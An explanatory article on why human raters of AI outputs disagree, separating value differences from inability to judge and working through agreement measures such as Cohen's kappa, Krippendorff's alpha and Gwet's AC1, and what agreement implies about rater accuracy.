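# Rater disagreement: telling a difference in values from an inability to judge

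## What disagreement between raters can mean

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what those systems produce. A rater judges an item, which might be one chatbot answer or a pair of answers, against a criterion such as correctness, helpfulness or harm. Developers use these judgements to train and score models. One person's judgement is a weak basis for either, so they usually ask several raters about the same item, and the raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two public collections of ratings. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other.

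A divided vote is hard to interpret because two different causes can produce the same counts. The raters may all have understood the item but wanted different things from it, or they may have had no way to tell which answer was right.

### From a vote to a trained model

One of those collections, MultiPref, contains about 10,000 pairs of answers to user requests. For each pair, four raters each picked a winner or declared a tie, and marked whether the winner was much or only slightly better. In the other, HelpSteer2, three to five raters gave each answer its own helpfulness score from 1 to 5.

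Developers usually then reduce the votes on each item to one label, by majority vote or by taking the mean, which discards most of this information. HelpSteer2, as first published, contained only the combined scores and excluded the items with the most disagreement.

The labels then train a reward model, which learns to score new answers the way the raters would. In the common Bradley-Terry design the reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

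P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring of two answers is about 88% when their rewards differ by 2, and falls to one half when the rewards are equal. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

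A majority vote labels a pair "A beats B" whether the raters split 6 to 4 or 10 to 0. Training on all ten votes from the 6 to 4 split should instead produce a reward gap of about 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% preference for A. But Zhang and colleagues found that reward models gave about as large a gap to divided pairs as to agreed ones, even when trained on every vote.

Benchmarks score models against human ratings, which they treat as the truth, and developers train safety filters on human labels of safe and unsafe text. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found no figure for agreement between raters in most major RLHF papers. Readers of a final score usually cannot find out whether it reflects the view of only a narrow majority of raters.

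All of this assumes that people can recognise a good output, which they mostly can for a short email. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that the assumption fails for specialist answers. For example, a novice may rate medical advice by its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it conveys the right urgency. They work for a company that builds evaluations from expert judgement, so they have an interest in this claim, but it is hard to dispute. Hiring experts only partly solves the problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the observation that experts specialise ever more narrowly, so there may be no single rater qualified to judge an answer that crosses several fields.

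In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, most of them produced by an unreleased model, and soon retracted or amended several. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems said it belonged in the bin. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI has also held back a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, a framework in physics, while five physicists try to convince themselves that it is correct.

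Long or numerous answers strain raters even when the material is not difficult. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too advanced for experts to understand. They are discussing AI-written code and experiments, but a rater with three minutes per answer faces the same problem. Researchers call methods for supervising AI on tasks that an unaided person cannot judge reliably scalable oversight.

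### Four causes

The simplest cause of disagreement is a slip, as when a rater misclicks, gets tired, or misses a line that a second reading would have caught. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had thirteen judges, all with a background in olympiad mathematics, mark 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Most of the conflicts came from an error that one judge had overlooked, so rewording the instructions would not have prevented them. If each judge errs independently at a rate *p*, then 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², and *p* is about 5%. Assuming independence may make this estimate too low, since two judges who miss the same subtle gap count as agreeing. Missing a subtle gap may also reflect the limit of a judge's ability rather than a slip.

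Raters sometimes disagree because the question is unclear. In an example from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), raters must tag the names in a text as places or organisations, and they meet a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". Both tags are defensible because the instructions don't cover a city name that stands for a government. The item may also lack information the raters need. Whether a post with a reclaimed slur counts as hate speech, for example, depends on who wrote it, which the raters may not know. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish ambiguity in the instructions from this second problem, which they call "impossibility" in the data. Someone using the ratings can group the two, since in both cases the raters need a better question or more context.

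Disagreement can also come from different values, when raters understand the item and the question but weigh what matters differently. Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 AI answers to invented mental-health messages. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the rubric's factors, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists differed most over suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent clinical outlook. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave most weight to culture.

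The researchers conclude that the disagreement came from differences in principle, not measurement error. That seems right for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Which reply keeps a suicidal person safer is partly a question of fact, and a rater with a coherent outlook can still be wrong about it. The same paper cites a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance.

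The remaining cause is inability to judge. One user in HelpSteer2 asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo *n*, and one of the answers offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. Raters who know some number theory see the error at once. The others have to judge the answer on other grounds, which will differ from rater to rater. Such disagreement is a competence failure, and so is agreement on the wrong answer by raters who cannot judge the item.

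Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of divided pairs by hand and found that errors in the answers played a part in 14% of them in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, while the length of the answers played a part in 38% and 44%. They conclude that most disagreement over preferences comes from taste or an underspecified request. These figures are uncertain because the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was just under 0.6), and their count would leave out any errors they also missed. The requests were also mostly everyday ones, and the share of disagreements that come from raters' inability to judge could be a good deal higher for long technical outputs.

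### The proof and the joke

Suppose ten raters read a proof written by an AI system, and six say it is correct while four say it is not. Ten raters also read a joke the system told, and six say it is too cruel for a general-purpose assistant while four would allow it. A majority vote labels the proof "correct" and the joke "too cruel". The mean is 0.6 for both items, and no statistic that uses only the counts can distinguish them.

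But the two cases seem to call for opposite responses. The proof either works or it doesn't, so if the raters can't tell, the developer needs a better way to judge it, such as a specialist, more time, or perhaps software that checks each step. Keeping both answers as the training target would teach a model to be 60% confident in a step that is either valid or invalid. With the joke, suppose that all ten raters get it, know whom it mocks, and disagree about how much cruelty is acceptable if it's funny. No one is a better judge of that, and even a professor of ethics would only add another opinion. In this case the developer should keep both answers on record and decide openly what the assistant should do, given that people differ.

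Confusing a difference in values with an inability to judge causes problems either way. If an expert settles the disagreement over the joke, one person's values replace those of ten people, and the result is wrongly treated as more accurate. Recording the disagreement over the proof as two perspectives treats a mistake as a legitimate opinion.

Both items may mix disagreement about fact with disagreement about values. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), expert graders who scored proofs from 0 to 7 sometimes differed at first over partial credit. The paper attributes this to ambiguity in the proofs and subjective judgement, and the graders settled their differences by discussion. The four raters who passed the joke may have missed a reference. So "fact" for the proof and "values" for the joke are starting guesses that the votes alone cannot confirm.

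Published advice on the value cases also conflicts. Goldfarb and colleagues rewrite a standard when disagreement over it persists, but they recognise some splits as "reasonable pluralism" among experts. They pass those to a larger group and take a majority vote if that group cannot agree, so the joke would still end up with a single label. Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions for subjective items. That can work in a limited sense, since a company may write a rule against jokes about the recently bereaved and raters can apply it even if they disagree with it. But this only moves the value disagreement to whoever writes the rules. Harvey and colleagues also cite a study of managers who treated every low-agreement rating as an error and refused to pay the raters, which fixes nothing if the question caused the disagreement.

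### From noise to information

For a long time, researchers treated disagreement between raters as error. The founding method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, assumes that each item has one hidden true label and that each rater has personal error rates, such as how often that rater says "correct" when the truth is "incorrect". An algorithm alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the error rates, using each to update the other, until both settle. Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus* that disagreement in such a model can only reflect unreliable raters, never an item with more than one reasonable answer.

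This worked reasonably well for tasks like tagging parts of speech, but poorly once researchers began asking large crowds about insults and hate speech. In 2015 Aroyo and Welty questioned whether crowdsourced items have a single truth, and in 2022 Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for legitimate differences between raters, rather than errors. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) go further in *Position*, arguing that developers should preserve such variation as an end in itself because it reflects the plurality of human values. Their argument is good for the joke but less helpful for the proof, and their examples of error (sloppiness, misread instructions, a faulty interface) omit conscientious raters who lack the ability to judge.

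*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on toxic online comments, comes closer to covering that rater. It sorts the reasons for disagreement into differences between raters, problems with the comment, unclear instructions, and randomness. Randomness roughly matches slips, and unclear instructions match the unclear question. But differences between raters include both a weak grasp of the language and a different sense of what is insulting, which are the two reasons a developer most needs to separate.

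The survey separates differences in values from inability to judge with a distinction that cuts across its headings. Some disagreement shrinks as raters get more context, subject knowledge or time, and some does not. The survey calls these reducible and irreducible. The distinction is useful because researchers can test it, though expertise may add new disagreement as well as remove old. Jafari's three raters still disagreed despite their psychiatric training.

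### What "beyond competence" means

An item is beyond a rater's competence when it has a right answer on the criterion in question and the rater cannot reliably reach that answer with the time, information and tools available. Competence in this sense depends on the item and the help available as well as on the rater, so the same rater may judge the next item well. The definition does not apply to the joke unless the raters disagree about a fact, such as whom the joke is about.

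*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes "sandwiching" experiments in scalable oversight, in which non-experts who cannot oversee a model unaided try to do so with some form of assistance. Researchers vary the assistance while keeping the same people, and measure how close the result comes to what experts would have achieved.

Similarly, the Open Proof Corpus let judges abstain from proofs that were outside their expertise or too convoluted, and only those with the right background graded undergraduate problems. Partway through, Dekoninck and colleagues gave the judges AI-written summaries that flagged possible gaps without offering a verdict. The judges reported that they then found errors faster and more accurately. This is only self-report, but it fits the definition, because a judge who can't assess a proof unaided may be able to assess it with a list of places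 to look.

Whether a rater can judge also depends on how the question is worded. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* uses specialists who cannot answer a question that spans several fields but can rule out an option in their own. For example, a cardiologist who cannot answer "what is the diagnosis?" may still be able to answer "is it this heart condition?"

Tools meant to help raters can also mislead them. OpenAI published its claimed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, an open question about the motion of fluids, together with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, but a rater who relied on the Lean check to judge the paper's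 proof would have been judging a different proof.

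## Measuring agreement on criteria that are hard to judge

Someone with conflicting ratings first needs to know how much the raters disagree, and on which items. Four measures of inter-rater agreement are common. They show where to look for a difference in values or an inability to judge, but none of them can tell the two apart.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label:

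p_o = items with matching labels / all items.

With more than two raters, the usual method is to find the share of rater pairs that agree on each item and average it over the items. Ten raters form 45 pairs. When they split 6 to 4, as they did over the proof and the joke, 15 pairs agree on one answer and 6 on the other, so agreement on each item is 21/45, or 47%.

Raw agreement is easy to explain and always worth reporting, but some matches happen by luck. Two people who flip coins will match on about half of yes-or-no items. If each instead says "correct" nine times in ten without reading anything, they will match on about 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). So the 90.4% agreement between the olympiad judges is impressive if about half the proofs were correct, but much less impressive if nearly all were.

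Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For each label, we multiply the share of items to which rater A gave it by the share to which rater B gave it, and p_e is the sum of these products. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often. It is suitable when two raters have both labelled every item using unordered categories.

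For ordered scores, weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected weighted disagreement. Under the common quadratic weights, a disagreement between scores of 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2.

### When serious flaws are rare

Suppose two raters check 100 AI answers for serious flaws. In one batch flaws are rare, and in another they are common.

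| | Rare flaws | Common flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say sound | 90 | 46 |
| Both raters say flawed | 2 | 46 |
| Only rater A says flawed | 4 | 4 |
| Only rater B says flawed | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| If one rater says flawed, chance that the other does | 33% | 92% |

The raters disagree on eight answers in each batch, yet kappa is 0.29 in the batch with rare flaws and 0.84 in the other. In the batch with rare flaws, each rater calls 94 of the 100 answers sound, so chance alone would give 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7% agreement. That leaves little room for the raters to do better than chance.

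Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The last row of the table suggests that the low value reflects a real problem, though some treat it as a defect of the formula. If the ratings are meant to catch serious flaws, the important measure is how often a second rater would confirm a flag, which here is only a third of the time. Most of the 92% comes from answers that neither rater found troubling. A rater who marked every answer "sound" without reading it would agree with rater A on 94% of them, more than rater B did, yet kappa for that pair would be 0.

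A low kappa caused by rare flaws is also unstable. If the raters had agreed that two of the eight disputed answers were flawed, one from each rater's list, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from just below 0 to about 0.65 for the batch with rare flaws, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for the other batch. A developer who wants to know whether raters can recognise serious flaws therefore needs many more flawed items, and may have to search for them. But kappa for a batch enriched with flawed items applies to that batch, and will usually be higher than kappa for ordinary traffic.

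### Krippendorff's alpha

Many rating projects don't fit the two-rater design. They use a pool of raters who each see some of the items, and the scores may be ordered. Krippendorff's alpha can handle all of this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o, the observed disagreement, is the average distance between ratings that different people gave to the same item. D_e, the expected disagreement, is the average distance between any two ratings in the data set, regardless of item. If ratings of the same item are no closer together than ratings picked at random, alpha is 0.

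The user chooses a measure of distance between two ratings that fits the scale. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference, and for ordered categories, it depends on how many ratings fall between the two values. An item with missing ratings still contributes whatever pairs it has, so only items with a single rating drop out.

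Alpha is the sensible default for three or more raters, incomplete data or an ordered scale, but it doesn't remove the problem with rare flaws. For the two batches above, alpha is 0.29 and 0.84, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

### Gwet's AC1

AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed as an answer to the kappa paradox, has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance:

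AC1 = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = Σ π_k(1 − π_k) / (q − 1).

Here q is the number of labels and π_k is the average share of ratings that went to label k. With two labels, p_e is 2π(1 − π), which is 0.5 when the labels are equally common and close to 0 when one dominates. The reasoning is that raters guess only on hard items, and a batch in which nearly everything gets the same label probably contains few hard items.

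AC1 is 0.84 for the batch with common flaws, the same as kappa, but 0.91 for the batch with rare flaws. It stays close to raw agreement and changes little with the mix of labels, so it is a reasonable choice when one label dominates and the user cares equally about every item. When the rare label is the important one, AC1 is a poor choice, because the rater who marks every answer "sound" without reading would score 0.94 with rater A, higher than the 0.91 of the rater who read them. Reports of AC1 should also give kappa or alpha and how often each label occurred.

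### Agreement in recent studies

Published agreement figures for hard criteria are mostly low, even when the raters are careful. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested whether research questions in astronomy, most of them machine-generated, had anticipated later science. Raters read abstracts of later papers and decided whether these had answered the question, partly addressed it, posed it without resolving it, or ignored it. Seven raters labelled 90 items: one non-expert, one professional annotation team counted as a single rater, and five AI models. The two human raters had written decision procedures and worked examples, but their kappa was only 0.17, both on this label and on a separate one for whether later work supported the question's premise. Their raw agreement was between 41% and 44%.

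Mao concludes that the poor agreement comes from vague categories. That is plausible, but the study had only two human raters, one of them a non-expert, so it can't rule out that rater's lack of astronomy knowledge as the cause. The non-expert's kappa with every other rater was 0.17 or lower. The professional team agreed somewhat more with the models, with kappas of 0.17 to 0.26, but that is still poor agreement.

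Experts in teaching reached higher agreement in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* by Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026). Participants worked through a group task in a chat with AI teammates, and two raters from New York University judged how well they resolved conflicts and managed the project. Both raters judged about a quarter of the 373 conversations. Kappa ranged from 0.45 to 0.64, after the raters had calibrated their standards against each other over several rounds. This range covers judgements of whether a conversation contained enough evidence to score and of what score from 1 to 4 it deserved. For the scores, the researchers used quadratic weights and included only conversations that both raters had scored, so disagreement about whether there was enough evidence could not lower the kappa for scores.

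The largest of these data sets comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of AI answers to health questions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians decided whether an answer met one of 34 criteria. Nearly all cases had exactly two raters. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so chance would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa is roughly 0.37.

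In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupation, such as legal briefs or engineering designs, without knowing which came from a person and which from an AI model. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, report 70.8% agreement between raters on 208 of the benchmark's 220 public tasks, although a comparison took more than an hour on average. Their measure gives half credit when one rater declares a tie and the other picks a winner, and it doesn't correct for chance. Weighted kappa and ordinal alpha correct for chance and are designed for ordered scores, although Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the ordering makes kappa and alpha less suitable. If the raters never declared ties and preferred each side equally often, 70.8% agreement would be about 0.42 after correcting for chance. It would be lower if they strongly favoured one side.

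Agreement in GDPval was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to those models' work being easier to tell from a professional's. They are probably right, but raw agreement would also rise simply because raters prefer the professional's work more often. If every rater preferred it nine times in ten, two raters would agree 82% of the time by chance.

These figures show that agreement among expert raters on a hard criterion can easily fall below 0.5. They can't be used to rank the criteria by difficulty, because the studies also differ in their labels, weights and choice of items.

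### Why one overall coefficient is not enough

A project usually has several criteria, and a single coefficient for all of them can be badly misleading. Suppose two raters judge 100 answers for politeness and 100 for originality. On politeness, each passes 90% of the answers, and their choices are unrelated, so both pass 81, both fail 1, and they split on 18. On originality the pattern is reversed, with 81 that both fail and 1 that both pass. Kappa is 0 on each criterion. But when the 200 judgements are pooled, the raters agree 82% of the time, passes and fails are equally common, and kappa is 0.64. The pooled kappa is high because both raters find most answers polite and few original, even though they agree no more than chance would predict about which answers are polite or original.

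The HealthBench figure has the same problem in a milder form. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion alone accounts for 15.8% of the variation in the physicians' labels, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. Without that share, the average kappa within a criterion would be about 0.25 instead of 0.37. The lower figure is a rough calculation from their published totals, but it is closer to measuring whether physicians can agree about a particular answer, which is what a developer needs to know. Disagreement also varied by topic, from 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for criteria about asking the user for more information.

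Breaking agreement down by difficulty often shows more than an overall figure. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, concordance among pathologists was 75.3% overall but only 48% for atypia, a borderline diagnosis. In HealthBench, physicians separately tagged user requests for uncertainty. Raters split on 28.0% of cases where the request was tagged for missing context or ambiguous wording, 13.4% where the tags recorded only genuine medical ambiguity, and 13.2% where they recorded no uncertainty. This suggests that unclear questions are one source of the disagreement, though the tags explain only about 3% of the variation.

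Developers should measure difficulty using something other than the ratings under study. Defining hard items as those on which raters disagree guarantees low agreement on hard items. Separate difficulty tags, answer length, or the time raters took would be better measures.

Agreement can also depend on who is rating. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) had psychology professors and doctoral students decide whether online texts expressed stigma. AC1 for three raters fell from 0.62 in one round to 0.22 in the next, after both the texts and one of the raters had changed. AC1 between the two raters who stayed was nearly unchanged, at 0.52 and then 0.49, while the new rater's AC1 with them was 0.08 and 0.11. The new rater found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, and the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The low overall agreement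 came from one rater's much lower threshold, although the 0.22 alone would suggest that nobody could judge the texts. That threshold could have been a mistake or a defensible view of stigma, and Baes and colleagues dealt with this question through discussion and clearer rules.

Cohen's kappa makes this sort of gap look smaller. For the new rater and the colleague at 30.0%, kappa is about 0.19, compared with an AC1 of 0.08. Cohen's formula gives raters with very different thresholds a lower expected agreement, so the agreement they reach counts for more. It helps to compare how often each rater uses each label before relying on any coefficient.

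In HealthBench, by contrast, differences in how lenient the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation, 81.8%, came from neither the physician nor the criterion. Some of it may come from physicians who would contradict themselves on a second reading, but no physician judged the same case twice, so this cannot be checked.

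Splitting the ratings into groups makes each coefficient less certain, because each group is smaller. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) asked crowd workers whether AI assistants had picked up on needs that users had not stated. Seventeen raters marked 60 responses as pass, partial or fail, and ordinal alpha was 0.69. For the three kinds of unstated need in the benchmark, with 20 responses each, alpha was 0.60, 0.61 and 0.69. The 95% intervals overlap heavily, so the study does not establish that one kind is harder to judge than another.

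### Cut-offs

Many papers compare their coefficient with a fixed threshold. The best-known thresholds come from Klaus Krippendorff, who advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. In 1977, Landis and Koch labelled a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. In the field trials for the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, a kappa of 0.60 to 0.79 counted as "very good". A coefficient of 0.60 is therefore moderate by Landis and Koch's labels, very good by those of the DSM-5 trials, and below Krippendorff's minimum.

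Fixed cut-offs for alpha also don't account for how common each label is. The two raters in the worked example disagreed on eight answers in a hundred in both batches, yet their alpha meets a threshold of 0.8 in one batch and misses 0.67 in the other. ProactBench's overall alpha of 0.69 is just above 0.67, but its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 0.76, and alpha is below 0.67 for two of the three kinds of need. Harfi and colleagues had also chosen responses so that an AI judge's passes, partials and fails were about equally common. Most of the models they tested passed fewer than a fifth of the cases in one category, so a sample with the natural mix of labels could well have produced a lower alpha.

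A cut-off can still serve as a warning. If the developer believes a criterion has a clear answer but alpha is 0.2, something is wrong with the criterion, the raters or the items, and the developer should find out which before training on the labels. But an alpha of 0.2 on whether a joke is too cruel may accurately reflect how much people differ.

A high agreement coefficient does not establish validity, meaning that the ratings measure what they are supposed to. Raters who cannot follow two technical answers might all prefer the longer one, and so agree perfectly without judging correctness. Developers can also raise agreement by replacing a question such as "Is the answer correct?" with an easier one, such as "Does the answer cite a source?" Dropping the raters who disagree also raises agreement. Harfi and colleagues excluded one person whose ratings had too little in common with the AI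 judge's, under a rule they had fixed in advance, and then used the remaining ratings to check that judge.

Mao's seven raters show how much agreement and validity can differ. The two most advanced models gave the same label to 67 of the 90 items, for a kappa of 0.60, although different companies built them. Each had a kappa of only 0.21 with the professional team. Developers often check an AI judge against other models because it is cheap, and here that check would have given a kappa about three times as high as a comparison with the professional team.

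## What disagreement proves, and what agreement leaves open

When a question has one right answer, a split vote proves that somebody is wrong. Of the ten raters who split 6 to 4 on whether the proof was correct, at least four made a mistake, whichever side was right. If all ten had called the proof correct, either all of them would be right or all of them would be wrong, and the votes alone would not favour either possibility.

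Disagreement between two raters limits their average accuracy. Whenever they disagree, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on a share *d* of the items, their average accuracy is at most 1 − *d*/2. The HealthBench physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so they were right at most 89% of the time on average, assuming that every case had a right answer. On a yes-or-no question, one of two disagreeing raters must be right, but both may be wrong when they agree, so the same votes are compatible with an average accuracy as low as 11%.

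### An alarm without an answer key

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this asymmetry to build an alarm for people who rely on judges they cannot check. Its example has 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges say which of two answers is better or declare a tie. The two judges are OpenAI's GPT-4 and the combined vote of the benchmark's creators.

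The method starts by counting how often each judge gave each answer. It then lists every possible set of totals for the answer key, such as 8 pairs where A is better, 9 where B is better and 8 ties, or 25 ties. For 25 pairs and three possible answers, there are 351 such sets.

For each key, the method works out what scores each judge could have achieved. Let n(x, y) be the number of pairs on which the judge said x and the truth was y. These counts must be non-negative whole numbers. Their sum over x must equal the key's total for y, and their sum over y must equal the judge's total for x. These constraints are linear, so a computer can find all the solutions.

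A smaller case shows how the constraints work. A judge labels ten items, four as A and six as B. Suppose the answer key contains seven As, and only one of the judge's Bs is right. The other five items labelled B must really be As, which leaves two As among the items the judge labelled A, so the judge can't have got three As right.

Finally, the user sets a requirement, for example that each judge be right on more than half of the pairs in every category. If no key lets both judges meet it, the alarm goes off.

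The table gives the two judges' answers, along with one key that lets both of them do fairly well.

| | A better | B better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from MT-Bench's creators | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Answers from GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A possible answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Most the creators could have right | 5 of 6 | 10 of 15 | 4 of 4 |
| Most GPT-4 could have right | 4 of 6 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 4 |

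In a second paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any requirement above about 46% would set off the alarm. His published counts do not support that figure. With the key in the table, both judges can be right on at least two-thirds of the pairs in every category, even when their answers are matched up pair by pair. The alarm goes off only for a requirement above two-thirds. Under such a requirement, a key could contain at most 5 As, because GPT-4 gave only 4, and by the same reasoning at most 14 Bs and 4 ties, which would cover only 23 of the 25 pairs.

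The logic is sound, but the alarm is less sensitive than he claims. He also compared the judges with the majority vote of other human experts. The creators matched the experts on only one of the four pairs where the experts preferred A, and GPT-4 matched them on at most one of the seven ties. Each judge therefore fell well below 50% in some category, yet an alarm set at 50% would not have gone off.

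The alarm is never false if each item has a right answer. But it cannot identify which judge is at fault, because that depends on which answer key is assumed. It also misses judges who make the same mistakes. The basic version, which compares only totals, can even miss judges who never agree. If two judges each answer "A" ten times and "tie" ten times but disagree on every item, their totals still match. A stricter version compares their answers item by item. At most one of these two judges can be right on each item, so they cannot both be right more than half the time.

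The more serious limit is the assumption that a right answer exists. Which of two chatbot answers is better may be partly a matter of taste. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that MT-Bench's human experts agreed only about 80% of the time, and he accepts that a test may have no correct answer key. An alarm could go off as easily for twenty jokes rated for cruelty as for twenty proofs, so it could mean either that a judge is failing or that the question has no single answer.

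He also suggests that researchers who build an answer key from expert votes should report the highest accuracy that the experts' disagreements allow. This would be useful because an agreement rate can sound better than the accuracy it implies. If the experts agreed 80% of the time, they were right at most 90% of the time on average, assuming there was a right answer.

### From agreement to accuracy

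An actual estimate of accuracy, as opposed to a ceiling, takes more assumptions. In the simplest case, two raters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability *p*, and they make their errors independently. They agree when both are right, with probability *p*², or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − *p*)². The expected agreement is therefore

a = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for *p* gives

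p = ½ ± ½√(2a − 1).

If the raters agree on 68% of items, the square root is 0.6, and *p* is either 80% or 20%, because two raters who are usually wrong can agree as often as two who are usually right. The 5% error rate estimated earlier for the olympiad judges came from taking the higher value of *p* in this formula, which was reasonable given their training. But the belief that raters do better than chance needs support other than their agreement, and it can be false when something in the item misleads them.

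Agreement also changes very little with accuracy when raters are close to guessing. Raters who guess agree on 50% of items, raters who are right 60% of the time agree on 52%, and raters who are right 70% of the time agree on 58%. With 100 items, an agreement rate of 55% has a 95% interval from about 45% to 65%. Even if the raters do no worse than chance, that range is consistent with any accuracy from 50%, which is pure guessing, to about 77%.

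The two raters may also differ in ability. If one is right with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, expected agreement is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so 68% agreement could also come from one rater who is right 95% of the time and another who is right 70% of the time. Adding a third rater gives enough equations to estimate each person's accuracy separately, as long as the errors are still independent.

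### Shared error

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail on hard items, because raters who cannot follow an argument may all rely on the same cue. Suppose 20% of an AI's proofs contain an error that both raters always miss because the paragraph around it sounds confident. On the other proofs, each rater is independently right 90% of the time. The raters agree on all of the first group and 82% of the second, or 85.6% overall. From that agreement rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 92%, but their true accuracy is 72%.

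An extra term accounts for the shared error:

a = p² + (1 − p)² + 2c.

Here *c* is the covariance between the two raters' successes, which is how much more often both are right than they would be if their successes were independent. We can estimate *a* from the ratings, but not *p* or *c*. If *c* can take any value, agreement of 68% is consistent with any accuracy from 16% to 84%.

Adding raters doesn't correct mistakes they all make. Nine raters who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, will produce a correct majority on about 98% of items. If all nine are wrong on the same 20% of items, the majority is right on only 80%, and every vote is unanimous. A developer who looked only at the votes would find the unanimous panel more convincing.

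Experts' judgements are often far from independent. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and suggests that consulting many experts often adds little. These figures don't measure shared error directly, since experts who are all correct also give similar answers. A better test is to compare experts' answers with what turned out to be true. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, did this with numerical forecasts and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well their panel performed. Forecasting a quantity differs from judging a finished answer, but people infer accuracy from agreement in both.

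### Is agreement necessary for expertise?

In 1974 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued that experts must agree with one another to count as experts. This holds when each question has one right answer, because disagreement then limits how accurate both people can be. If two people are each right at least 90% of the time, they can disagree on at most 20% of items, so two supposed experts who agree on only 60% cannot both be that accurate. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient for expertise, because shared errors can produce any amount of agreement.

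When two raters disagree, one of them may still be an expert. A specialist on a panel with nine novices may disagree with most of them most of the time. Many projects remove the rater with the lowest agreement, which in this case would remove the only person who could judge the item.

A more basic reply is that some expertise doesn't aim at a single answer. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, propose two other necessary conditions. An expert must discriminate, responding differently to different cases, and must be consistent, treating similar cases alike. They combine the two in a ratio, so a judge scores well by drawing many distinctions reliably. A film critic could do this and still disagree with every other critic. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues, who each had a coherent clinical outlook, might do the same.

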